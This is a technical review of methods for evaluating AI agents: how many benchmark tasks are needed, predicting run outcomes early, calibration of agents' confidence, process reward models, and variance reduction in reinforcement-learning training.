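The number of tasks needed to compare two agents varies greatly between benchmarks. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, replayed finished results to see when part of a benchmark gives the same verdict on two agents as the whole. A share of the tasks counted as enough if the verdict was wrong in at most 5% of cases in either direction and at most a quarter of cases were left undecided. AppWorld, where agents operate apps, needed 15% of its tasks, the customer-service benchmark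 tau-bench 25%, and SWE-bench Verified 90%. For the smaller SWE-bench Lite, even 95% wasn't enough.

Some allocation methods aim to find failures rather than estimate how often they occur. In *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation*, Maji and Ghose Chowdhury (2026) direct runs towards scenarios where failures are likely and costly. With 50 runs, they found 86% of the failures that a perfect search could have found, weighted by impact, compared with 25% for equal allocation. The share of failures among the targeted runs would greatly overstate how often the agent fails.

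### Do the gains extend to runs that last for hours?

No one appears to have published a test of these corrections on runs of several hours. Sakib's agent could make at most 21 tool calls per task. Dong et al. and Shen et al. used only questions that a model answers in one response. Martinon et al. used real agent records, but they measured savings in expert labels. Ndzomga and Huang worked with finished benchmark results, which show how many tasks a comparison needs but not how well a correction works as runs get longer.

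Giving both agents the same tasks is the safest choice for long runs, because it adds no work and doesn't depend on how the runs unfold. Random expert checks also remain unbiased at any length, although each check takes longer on a long run. Sampling alternative commands takes a lot of computation when a run has hundreds of steps. A tester can sample at only a few steps without adding bias, as long as the choice of each step depends only on what happened before the agent acted.

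## Can an unfinished run show how it will end?

Most of the corrections in the last section need finished runs, so they don't shorten any single run. A tester could save more computation by stopping a run as soon as its result looks clear and recording the predicted result. Shi and colleagues built EarlyEval to do this, and it reproduces the ranking of agents almost perfectly. But when other researchers compared attempts at the same task, predictors of this kind could barely identify early on which attempts would fail. Both results can be right, because a predictor can preserve the ranking of agents even if it predicts individual runs poorly.

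### How EarlyEval stops a run

EarlyEval learns from other agents' finished runs on the same benchmark. It cuts each run into prefixes, one per step, and labels each prefix with the run's final outcome. It describes each prefix with about 500 numbers. Some record behaviour, such as how many edits the agent has made, how long ago it last ran a test and whether it keeps repeating an action. Others summarise the text of the task, the commands and their output. If the benchmark has reference solutions, a further set measures how much the agent's work overlaps with them.

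After every step, one classifier estimates the probability that the run will succeed and another estimates the probability that it will fail. The run stops when either estimate reaches a threshold, such as 0.95. If neither does, the run continues to the end and its real outcome counts. The classifiers are sets of decision trees that take less than a millisecond per step.

In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, a coding agent took 45 steps to repair a function that returned file paths with the wrong kind of slash. It made its only change to the source code at step 23 and spent the rest of the run testing. An observer who knew the correct fix could have stopped the run right after that change.

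To test EarlyEval on unfamiliar agents, Shi and colleagues trained it on all agents but one, applied it to the one left out, and repeated this for every agent. On Terminal-Bench, where the same model appears in several harnesses, they also removed from the training data every run that used the tested agent's model or, in a separate test, its harness. Toolathlon is a set of 108 tasks that require many different tools.

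| Benchmark | Agents | Steps saved | Average shift in success rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 26.0% | 1.1 points | 0.991 |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen model | 37 | 24.6% | 2.0 points | 0.959 |
| Terminal-Bench, unseen harness | 37 | 12.7% | 0.9 points | 0.994 |
| Toolathlon | 22 | 23.0% | 0.9 points | 0.994 |

Only the SWE-bench row uses both classifiers. The success classifier was unreliable on the other benchmarks, so those rows use the failure classifier alone. Lowering the threshold saves more steps but also distorts the results more. At 0.75, EarlyEval saved 63% of the steps on SWE-bench Verified, and the average shift grew to 4.1 points. Shi and colleagues chose their thresholds after seeing these shifts, so a new user should expect slightly larger shifts.

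The high rank correlation is less surprising given that 65% of the SWE-bench runs finished normally and kept their real outcomes. EarlyEval predicted success in 20.4% of runs and was wrong in 6.1% of those. It predicted failure in 14.4% and was wrong in 3.3% of those. The net effect on the success rate is

0.204 × 0.061 − 0.144 × 0.033 ≈ 0.008.

That is 0.8 points too high, which matches the average shift that Shi and colleagues report when errors in opposite directions can cancel.

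EarlyEval is more useful for comparing agents than for estimating one agent's score, because any bias the agents share cancels. One ordinary sweep of SWE-bench Verified has a standard deviation of about 1.5 points. Saving 26% of the steps lets a tester run 1.35 sweeps in the steps of one, which lowers the standard deviation to 1.3. With a bias of 0.8 points, the total error in a single agent's score is then √(1.3² + 0.8²) ≈ 1.5, about the same as for one ordinary sweep. With more steps available, ordinary runs are better, because extra runs don't reduce the bias. Shi and colleagues recommend EarlyEval for repeated tests during development and not for official scores.

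### Predictors with more to go on

A predictor may do better if it is given finished attempts at the same task. *Divergent Paths* (Gill, Gogia and Guzmán, 2026) introduces one such predictor, Precog-RM. A standard text-embedding model turns each action and each reply from the environment into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning. A small neural network then turns the whole sequence into a single point, and is trained to place the successful runs of a task close together and far from the failed ones. For a new task, the tester supplies a few finished runs. Precog-RM averages the successes into one point and the failures into another, and judges a new run by which point is closer.

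Gill and colleagues tested Precog-RM on customer service (Tau2-Bench), function calls (BFCLv3) and medical diagnosis (AgentClinic). They ran each of three models 50 times per task, kept only tasks with both successes and failures, and calculated the AUROC separately for each task. With about 33 labelled runs per task, the average AUROC on finished runs was 0.93 to 0.95 for customer service, 0.87 to 0.92 for function calls and 0.78 to 0.87 for diagnosis. Differences in task difficulty can't explain these figures, because each AUROC compares runs of the same task, so a finished run contains a lot of information about its result.

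Unfinished runs are harder to judge. Gill and colleagues stopped a run once Precog-RM predicted its outcome with at least 90% confidence. In customer service, this rule stopped 45% of runs and saved 20% of the steps, but 16% of the predictions for the stopped runs were wrong, so about 7% of all runs would have received the wrong result. In function calling, the rule stopped 37% of runs and saved 16% of the steps, and 10% of the predictions were wrong. Precog-RM's predictions for diagnosis were close to chance.

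The method is also awkward for evaluation because the finished runs it needs already give an estimate of the success rate. The two averages don't depend on how many runs succeeded, so the method treats one success and nine failures the same as five of each. The predicted probabilities will therefore tend to be too high on tasks the agent rarely solves.

Precog-RM makes more sense in training, where an agent attempts the same task many times anyway. Gill and colleagues used it while training an 8-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, with each stopped run's predicted result as its reward. One setting cut computation by 47.3%, and the trained model succeeded on 31.9% of test tasks, against 35.0% without early stopping. The difference is within the spread between training runs. A more cautious setting, which always let 4 of every 16 attempts finish, cut computation by 10.1%, and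 the trained model succeeded on 35.6% of test tasks.

Another option is to predict how a run will end from the model's internal computations. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear classifiers, called probes, on the model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. The agents used models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters and took up to 20 turns in a text-based crafting game or up to 10 in a simulated shop. After the first turn of the crafting game, the probes for two of the three models had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81. A classifier given only the agent's behaviour was barely better than chance at that point.

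Ruan and colleagues placed a check after each of the first six turns and set the thresholds so that about 90% of the runs that would have succeeded got through all six. This saved 25% to 60% of the generated text, depending on the model and environment. When they required 95% to get through, the largest saving was 45%.

A developer who stops runs early to avoid wasted work may accept losing one success in ten. With the same loss, a tester who records every stopped run as a failure would report a success rate of 36% for an agent whose true rate is 40%. Ruan and colleagues calculate that a tester needs at least 299 successful runs to show with 95% confidence that the checks lose at most 1% of successes, even if the checks stop none of those runs.

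### Is the predictor recognising a hard task or a failing run?

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues' two tasks, which an agent solved nine times and once in ten attempts, show where a misleading pooled AUROC comes from. There are 10 × 10 = 100 ways to pair a success with a failure, of which 18 come from the same task and 82 from different tasks. A predictor that knows only the two success rates orders 81 of the 82 correctly and can only guess on the 18, so its pooled AUROC is

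(81 + 18 × 0.5)/100 = 0.90.

In general, if w is the share of pairs from the same agent and task,

pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 − w) × AUROC between tasks or agents.

In the data of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, w is below 0.0007. Raising the within-task AUROC from 0.5 to 1.0 would therefore add less than 0.0004 to the pooled AUROC if the comparisons between tasks stayed the same.

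The predictor was trained on 80,036 coding runs by three Llama 3 models. The last row shows results for a predictor that uses only each model's failure rate on each task.

| Turns seen | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| None, only past failure rates | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also tested EarlyEval's features on 67,074 runs by a much stronger model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, with the test tasks left out of training. The pooled AUROC reached 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so it can only reflect differences between tasks. Within tasks, the AUROC stayed between 0.45 and 0.52 through the first five steps and was still below 0.58 at the end of the run, when the pooled AUROC was 0.77.

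Hidden states did no better in a set of SWE-bench runs where two open models attempted each task ten times. Probes on the first ten turns had average within-task AUROCs of 0.509 and 0.513. The probes could identify the agent's software project almost perfectly, so the hidden states contained plenty of information about the task. For one model, the data could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.55 or more, but not a weaker signal.

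This doesn't refute Ruan and colleagues, who used smaller models and shorter tasks. But they calculated their AUROCs across tasks. They tested each probe only on tasks left out of its training data, which prevents it from memorising a task but not from using signs that a new task is hard. They ran every task several times, so they could calculate within-task AUROCs from the same data.

Timing a prediction by the percentage of a run completed can also inflate results. A checkpoint at 25% depends on the run's final length, which nobody knows at the time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that one published predictor had an AUROC of 0.63 at such a checkpoint, but only 0.57 at a similar point set by a fixed number of turns. Predicting the outcome from final length alone gave an AUROC of 0.61.

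### When do attempts at the same task become distinguishable?

Predictions improve later in a run, even when short runs are excluded. Among the Llama runs that lasted at least ten turns, the within-task AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Another system, *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026), which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite, doesn't stop any run during the first 20 steps. Its training data included pairs of successful and failed runs of the same task. It used 15% to 20% fewer tokens while wrongly stopping 5% of successful runs.

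*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the signal changes during long web searches. The study tested five open models on each of three sets of hard questions, with eight runs per question. At every step, the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100. The study also recorded how uncertain the model was about its choice of words.

Halfway through a run, no signal had an average AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were below 0.70. At the end, stated confidence reached 0.85. Combining the signals in one classifier didn't improve the early predictions. These AUROCs pool attempts at different questions, so they probably overstate how well the signals distinguish attempts at the same question.

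Li and colleagues attribute the late jump to changes of direction. An agent may be confident in a lead that it later drops, or doubtful just before it finds a better one. They detected these changes from phrases like "let me try a different approach". On BrowseComp, a set of hard web-search questions, 87% of runs contained at least one change, and the average run had 8.5. Before the last change, the correlation between confidence and correctness was below 0.15 for every model and benchmark. Within five steps after it, the correlation rose to between 0.3 and 0.5.

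The explanation is plausible, but the steps after the last change are also closer to the end, when the agent has more evidence. A comparison with command-line tasks gives the explanation some support. Agents changed direction less often on those tasks, perhaps because their commands alter files and a new approach has to deal with what the old one left behind. For three models, the AUROC of stated confidence halfway through was between 0.66 and 0.78. But the command-line tasks may also vary more in difficulty, which would by itself raise a pooled AUROC.

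In some tasks, the result depends on luck in the last step. Gill and colleagues took medical runs that were complete except for the diagnosis and had the same model write the diagnosis ten times. For the three models in their main tests, 17% to 34% of runs produced a real mixture of right and wrong answers. Even a predictor given the exact chance of a correct diagnosis for each run would have an AUROC of only 0.89 to 0.95.

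Across 17 models on personal-assistant tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that stronger models failed less predictably (a rank correlation of −0.66). The within-task AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest model, but only 0.44 and 0.49 for the two strongest. This may be because weak agents fail in obvious ways, such as repeating a broken command, while strong agents fail after work that looks sensible. One exception is Precog-RM, which did best on customer-service runs by the strongest of its three models. If the pattern holds for most predictors, early stopping will work worst for the newest agents, which are usually the ones a tester wants to measure.

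### Can an agent judge its own progress?

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked a second copy of the same model to read a partial run at three checkpoints and estimate its chance of success. They tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The AUROC ranged from 0.49 to 0.64 across the checkpoints, and the average estimates were also far from the true success rates.

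| Model | True success rate | Estimate at 25% of run | At 50% | At 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% |

A tester who used these estimates as scores would rank Gemini 3 Pro first at every checkpoint, although it succeeded least often. The falling averages show that the estimates are wrong, because correct forecasts should keep the same average as runs go on. The drop in confidence didn't identify the failures either, because it was almost equal in successful and failed runs. For Claude Opus 4.5, confidence fell slightly more in the successful ones.

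Confidence at the end of these runs was not much better. When copies of the models reviewed the finished patches, their confidence had AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.58, far below the 0.85 that Li and colleagues found for web searches. The reviewers could read the code but not run it, which may explain part of the difference.

AUROC can't detect errors in the average estimate. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026), which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite, makes this criticism and proposes a "trajectory proper score" to assess whether probabilities remain meaningful from one prefix to the next. A simple way to do something similar is to average the Brier scores after, say, 10, 20 and 30 steps, using fixed weights. The expected score is then best only when the estimate at every checkpoint is the true probability.

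The weights must not depend on how the run turns out. EarlyEval gives each prefix a weight of 1/(T + 1), where T is the final number of steps, so that long runs don't dominate training. Suppose half of the runs from some state succeed after 20 steps in total and the other half fail after 60. The weighted share of successes is

(1/21)/(1/21 + 1/61) ≈ 0.74,

although the true probability is 0.5. EarlyEval uses the same weights when it calibrates its probabilities, so it can be too optimistic wherever failures take longer. This may be part of the reason why it overstated success rates on SWE-bench Verified.

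### Why can the ranking survive?

If a predictor uses only task difficulty, replacing every outcome with its predictions would give all agents the same score. It can still preserve the agents' ranking if its predictions replace outcomes only on the easiest and hardest tasks and the agents run the rest to completion.

Suppose a benchmark has 40 hard tasks that earlier agents almost never solved, 30 easy ones that they almost always solved, and 30 in between. The predictor stops every run on a hard or easy task at the first step, recording a failure if the task is hard and a success if it is easy. It therefore uses no information from those runs.

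| Agent | Hard tasks solved | Middle tasks solved | Easy tasks solved | True success rate | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 2% | 50% | 98% | 45.2% | 45.0% |
| Stronger | 4% | 70% | 99% | 52.3% | 51.0% |
| New kind | 30% | 60% | 90% | 57.0% | 48.0% |

The method avoids 70% of the runs and measures the first two agents well, because they resemble the agents it learned from. The third agent, which has learned to solve some of the hard tasks, is the best of the three. But its recorded score is nine points too low, which puts it behind the stronger of the other two, and more runs wouldn't correct the error.

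EarlyEval is more cautious than this, and it does use the run. Removing its behavioural features reduced the share of steps it saved on SWE-bench Verified from 26.0% to 16.4%. But behaviour can also show that a task is hard, for example if every agent that attempts it gets the same errors. The within-task tests suggest that much of EarlyEval's predictive information is about task difficulty, although they used different agents and tasks from the original study.

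The published results show signs of the bias in the example. On SWE-bench Verified, early stopping raised the average agent's score by 0.8 points but lowered the top three agents' scores by 0.2 to 1.4 points. The best agent, Gemini 3 Pro, lost 2.2 points of its lead over the average. On Toolathlon, the average agent lost 0.9 points and the top three lost 1.2 to 2.2. Strong agents have more successful runs that a failure classifier can stop by mistake.

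The effect of early stopping also depends on the harness. In the Terminal-Bench test with unseen models, it lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by 4.6 points in the OpenHands harness and 1.2 in Claude Code. This changed the measured difference between the two harnesses by 3.4 points, so a developer comparing them could easily draw the wrong conclusion about which is better.

Leaving out one agent at a time is a fairly easy test of this problem, because the remaining agents usually include some of similar ability. A harder test would be to train the predictor only on older, weaker agents and apply it to a new generation. Precog-RM's results suggest that variety in the training data helps. When trained on one model's runs, Precog-RM had an average AUROC of 0.80 on the other models. Adding a second model's runs raised this to 0.84, close to the 0.86 for models it had trained on. On a benchmark missing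 from its training data, it did no better than an untrained version of the same network.

As in prediction-powered inference, a tester can remove the bias by checking a random sample. If a random share q of the stopped runs continue to the end, the score for those runs is

f + (Y − f)/q,

where f is the predicted result and Y the real one. The other stopped runs keep the score f.

The correction uses up most of the saving, however, so nearly all of EarlyEval's advantage depends on leaving its predictions unchecked. A sweep of 500 tasks with a standard deviation of 1.5 points implies a variance of about 0.1125 per run. On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval gave the wrong result to about 1.7% of all runs. If half of the stopped runs continue, the variance rises to about 0.130, and the saving in steps falls from 26% to 13%. Multiplying the variance by the remaining share of steps gives 0.130 × 0.87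 ≈ 0.113, so the tester gets about the same precision for the same number of steps as without early stopping. Letting about 70% of the stopped runs continue is close to optimal, but improves on ordinary testing by only about 2%.

### When is it worth stopping or interrupting a run?

Outside evaluation, someone may want to abandon bad runs to solve more tasks with the same budget. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues simulated this by replaying stored SWE-bench runs. They first decided which runs to stop using a predictor based on the first five turns, with no information about task difficulty. The agent solved 17 to 49 fewer of the 250 tasks this way than when they chose tasks by difficulty. Adding the predictor to the difficulty-based method didn't help.

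In simulations with better predictors, stopping runs became worthwhile at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Real predictors reached only 0.50 to 0.55 early in a run. On a second set of tasks, even a perfect predictor didn't help until the budget reached 25 million tokens. A likely reason is that an agent with a small budget can concentrate on easy tasks, where few runs fail.

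Choosing tasks by difficulty was much more effective. In another set of runs, with a budget of 2 million tokens, the agent solved 162 of 500 tasks this way, compared with 53 when it took the tasks in turn. So a predictor that uses no information about individual runs can still be valuable. The thresholds of 0.84 and 0.93 don't carry over to evaluation, though, because a tester has to measure every task and cares more about bias than the number of tasks solved.

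Better training labels might reduce false stops. A failed run often begins with the same sensible steps as a successful one, yet EarlyEval labels all of its prefixes as failures. *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead used a language model to find the first serious mistake that the agent never corrected, and labelled only the prefixes from that point on as failing. At a stopping threshold of 0.5, the share of successful runs that the monitor wrongly stopped fell from about 90% to 28%.

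Part of that drop is automatic, because fewer failure labels lead to lower predicted risks, so a fixed threshold stops fewer runs. Pan and colleagues also compared methods at equal rates of false stops, but they did not compare the two kinds of label this way. When they allowed their monitors to stop 20% of successful runs, the best monitors caught about 44% of failures after the decisive mistake. With a limit of 5%, the best monitors caught about a quarter.

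Labeling runs by their first mistake also changes what the monitor predicts. If half of the runs from some state succeed and the others make their first serious mistake later, the state's correct value is 0.5, which is the average of the final outcomes. The new labels instead mark all of these runs as on track up to that state. They are useful for deciding when to step in, but the monitor's predictions can't replace outcomes in an estimate of the success rate.

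Acting on an accurate warning can still do harm. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a study by Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026), in which a critic predicted failures well on stored runs but lowered the success rate when it intervened, because it disrupted runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

Suppose a critic flags 80% of failing runs and only 10% of successful ones. Its intervention rescues 10% of the failing runs it flags and ruins 70% of the successful ones. For an agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the change in the success rate is

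0.4 × 0.8 × 0.1 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.7 = −0.01,

a loss of one point. For an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the same critic adds five points. Whether to intervene therefore depends on the agent and on what the intervention does, as well as on the critic's accuracy.

Li and colleagues compared two ways of using an agent's stated confidence in web searches. One made the agent stop and reconsider whenever its confidence fell below 80 during the run. The other let it finish, then restarted the task if its final confidence was below 90, telling the agent that its previous answer was probably wrong. Restarting gave higher accuracy for a similar number of steps, with both models on all three benchmarks. A tester who allows such restarts is measuring the agent together with its restart rule, and should report the success rate and resource use of the combination.

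## Do scores for single steps track success, and do they survive training?

A process reward model scores every step of a run, whereas early stopping needs one forecast for the whole run. Step scores can show where a run went wrong, help choose the best of several runs, and give an agent more feedback in training. But "a good step" can mean three things, and a model that measures one accurately may be useless for measuring the others.

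### Three meanings of a good step

Let s be the state before a step, a the agent's action, and V(s) the agent's chance of success from s, as before. Let Q(s, a) be its chance of success if it takes action a and then continues as usual. A step score can measure

- correctness, which is 1 if the action is right by some stated standard and 0 if it is wrong;
- value, Q(s, a), the chance of success after the action;
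- advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), the amount by which the action raised or lowered that chance.

Suppose an agent starts a debugging task with a 10% chance of success. It finds the faulty function, which raises the chance to 30%. It then misunderstands the fault and makes a wrong edit, but the edit triggers an error message that reveals the real cause, so the chance rises to 70%. Finally, it writes accurate documentation that nobody asked for, which uses up time and lowers the chance to 60%.

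| Step | Correctness | Value | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds the faulty function | 1 | 0.30 | +0.20 |
| Makes a wrong but revealing edit | 0 | 0.70 | +0.40 |
| Writes unneeded documentation | 1 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

The wrong edit has the lowest score for correctness and the highest for value and advantage. The documentation is correct and leaves the agent in a good position, but it wasted time.

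Advantage is the natural measure for deciding which actions to encourage, but it can't be used to compare agents. V(s) is the average of Q(s, a) over the actions the agent might take, so an agent's average advantage is zero however skilled it is. A tester could score both agents' actions using a third agent's value function, but that brings back the problem that a half-finished task can be worth more to one agent than to another.

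To score a whole run, a tester has to combine the step scores. In the example, the last value is 0.60, the lowest is 0.30 and the mean is 0.53. If the values are accurate, the last one is the right choice, because it already reflects everything that happened earlier. The minimum would penalise the run for a difficulty the agent has overcome. For correctness scores, the minimum makes more sense, at least in a mathematical proof, where one wrong step can invalidate the result. It is too strict for agent tasks, because an agent can often undo a wrong step. The mean is too lenient, since a run with 99 correct steps and one fatal error scores 0.99.

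### How people and models label the steps

Process reward models learn from labelled steps, and the labelling method determines which of the three quantities they learn.

Annotators usually label steps for correctness. In *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) had experts label 8,509 steps from 1,000 runs by five models. A step gets +1 if it is correct and advances the task, 0 if it is reasonable but has little effect, and −1 if it is wrong or harmful. After an error, every later step that depends on it also gets −1 until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated.

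Two experts labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. They could see labels from three language models, which may have raised their agreement. When a separate group labelled 100 of the runs without seeing the models' labels, its labels matched the originals on 84% of steps. The experts often overruled the models, and Fan and colleagues conclude that showing the models' labels introduced little bias. Even so, the human labels differed on about 11% to 16% of steps.

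In *ToolComp* (2025), annotators also rewrite each incorrect step, and the model continues from the corrected version. This produces a correct solution and a label for every step. But the model never has to continue from its own mistakes, so its share of correct steps is probably higher than it would be if it worked alone.

Continuations from a saved state can estimate its value without human judgement, but the estimates are noisy. With eight continuations and a true value of 0.5, the standard error is 0.18. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is 0.25, which is probably larger than the effect of most single steps. Reducing it to 0.05 would take about 200 continuations from each state, or around 10,000 for a run of 50 steps.

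Model judges take the least human effort. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) contains pairs of actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. Some pairs come from failed runs in which a language model picked the first wrong step and proposed a correction. Three other models then voted on whether the correct action was better. In a sample of 100 verified pairs, people agreed with the verdict 96% of the time.

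### How accurate are the scores on agents' steps?

Fan and colleagues tested 20 language models as judges against the human labels. They measured how often a judge labeled a step correctly, and how often it found the first error in a run (or correctly reported that there was none).

| Judge | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
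| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 38.9% |

Based on the shares of correct steps in the data, a judge that called every step correct would have a step accuracy of about 63%. The 30-billion-parameter model is only slightly better than this baseline, and the 4-billion-parameter model is worse. Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B both called too many steps correct. They had the most trouble with neutral steps, understandably, since it often becomes clear only later whether a search was useful.

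Finding the first error is harder than labelling steps as right or wrong, partly because one early error can make many later steps wrong, so a judge that detects it two steps late still labels most steps correctly. First-error accuracy is therefore the more useful metric for someone who wants to know what caused a failure.

Li and colleagues used an easier test, in which the judge sees the history of the run and chooses the better of two actions. Guessing would score 50%. On 984 pairs, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored between 73% and 75%. Four process reward models trained for mathematics or web browsing scored between 49% and 53%, so their training did not carry over to other tools.

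The effect of training on tool use depended on the method. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on pairs from two of their four source benchmarks. On one of the other two, the original model chose correctly 63.5% of the time. Training it to copy the labels lowered this to 38.1%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 84.7%. The reinforcement-trained version also had the best overall average, 78.6%.

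Results on pairs from the function-calling benchmark BFCL cast doubt on the labels. GPT-5 chose correctly only 44.1% of the time, and most other untrained models also did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. This is surprising because GPT-5 was one of the three models that had voted on the labels, though only a unanimous vote guaranteed that a pair was kept. Perhaps many of these pairs had mixed votes, or the wording of the question changed the answer. The trained model's 86.4% on the same pairs may partly reflect patterns introduced by the labelling process.

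### Do good steps go with success?

In the human labels, successful runs have many more correct steps than failed ones.

| Benchmark | Correct steps, successful runs | Correct steps, failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 82.3% | 25.5% |
| GAIA (web research) | 80.9% | 27.1% |
| BFCL (function calls) | 91.8% | 64.3% |
| Tau2-Bench (customer service) | 89.3% | 47.3% |

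These gaps probably overstate how well step quality would predict success. The annotators had the official solutions, and the rule for dependent steps turns one early error into a long series of −1 labels. The table also compares runs of different tasks, so part of the gap may exist only because agents take more wrong steps on hard tasks. Even failed function-calling runs consist mostly of correct steps.

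Comparing agents by their share of correct steps can be misleading. Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the five models that produced the runs, had the lowest success rate but a relatively high share of correct steps. Fan and colleagues found that it often gave up early on hard tasks, before it could make many errors. An agent that takes two correct steps and stops scores 100%, while one that takes eight correct steps and then two wrong ones scores 80%, even though it got much further.

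Step scores can still help to choose among runs of one task. Fan and colleagues took eight runs for each question in a set from GAIA and had a judge pick one. With DeepSeek-V3.2 in reasoning mode as the judge, picking the first run it expected to succeed gave 56.6% correct answers. Using step scores to choose among all the runs it expected to succeed gave 64.2%. All five judges did better with the combination, but the percentages correspond to 53 questions, so this judge gained four questions and the smallest gain was one. For the three strongest judges, choosing by the share of good steps alone did slightly worse than choosing by the predicted outcome alone.

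Li and colleagues also used judges to choose among eight candidates. Judges that were more accurate on the pairs improved results more, and those below 50% accuracy often made results worse than using no judge.

### Why accurate steps may not add up to success

If an agent completes each step correctly with probability p, independently of the others, and can't repair errors, it gets through t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate how long a task can be before the success rate drops to s:

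H = ln(s)/ln(p).

An agent with 99% step accuracy has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task, and one with 99.9% has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. The 0.9-point difference would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long.

This makes step accuracy a poor basis for estimating success on long tasks. Suppose a tester checks 1,000 steps and finds 990 correct. The 95% interval for step accuracy is about 98.4% to 99.6%, which corresponds to a success rate between 20% and 67% on 100-step tasks. These figures assume perfect labels, but the best judge in Fan and colleagues' test mislabelled 18% of steps.

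The formula also assumes that step accuracy stays constant. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that maps words to numbers. Each turn, it receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69.

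Accuracy fell as the runs went on, and Sinha and colleagues suspected that the models were copying their own mistakes. To check, they edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the record contained, the more new errors the models made. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean record, but errors in the record made them less accurate too. Because the researchers inserted the errors themselves, hard tasks or weak models can't explain the result.

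Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not show this effect. Their accuracy was the same whatever the record contained, possibly because they worked out each turn afresh. Most current agents reason in this way, so the effect may be smaller for them. In real tasks, though, an error can also change a file or send an email, and reasoning before the next step does not undo that. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of them, depending on the benchmark, resembled the effect. This is weaker evidence, since an agent may repeat a mistake because it can't solve the task.

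If errors lead to more errors, they will cluster in some runs, which makes average step accuracy even less informative about success. Suppose two agents both have 98% step accuracy on 50-step tasks, which is one error per run on average, and any error makes a run fail. If the first agent's errors are independent, it succeeds in 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 36% of runs. The second makes no errors in 80% of its runs and five in each of the others, so it succeeds 80% of the time. The agents differ in how often they make a first error, which average step accuracy doesn't measure.

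### Less noise in training

In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks, and an algorithm makes each action more or less likely depending on how much credit it gets. The simplest method credits every action in a run with the run's outcome. This is right on average, but in a single run it can reward bad actions and punish good ones.

Subtracting a baseline reduces this noise. If π(a) is the probability that the agent takes action a, and R is the reward of the run, the update is proportional to

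(R − b) ∇log π(a),

where ∇ stands for the change with respect to the model's parameters. Whatever the baseline b is, it doesn't shift the average update as long as it doesn't depend on the action, because

Σ π(a) ∇log π(a) = Σ ∇π(a) = ∇1 = 0.

The baseline is therefore a control variate, and the value function is a good choice for it. In the earlier example of tasks with success rates of 90% and 10%, subtracting each task's rate lowers the variance of the credit from 0.25 to 0.09.

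In *T1*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 122-billion-parameter agent for command-line tasks with a learned baseline, called a critic. They measured the critic by explained variance, the share of the variation in reward that it predicts. A negative value means that the baseline adds noise. A critic with no prior training started at −33.6 and stayed below zero for about half of the training run. A critic first trained on other tasks stayed above zero throughout and levelled off between 0.71 and 0.86.

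These figures don't show that the critic could tell good runs of a task from bad ones. The reward was the number of checks a run passed, divided by 20, and tasks had different numbers of checks, so a critic could explain much of the variance by recognising tasks with many easy checks. In trials with a smaller model, Yang and colleagues found that the agent's reward did not increase when the critic learned faster.

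Another approach, GRPO, needs no critic. It runs each task several times and uses the average reward as the baseline. If every run fails, they all get zero credit and the agent learns nothing from them. *TEV* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) calculates that with eight runs per task, all eight fail in 66% of groups when the success rate is 5%, and in 92% when it is 1%.

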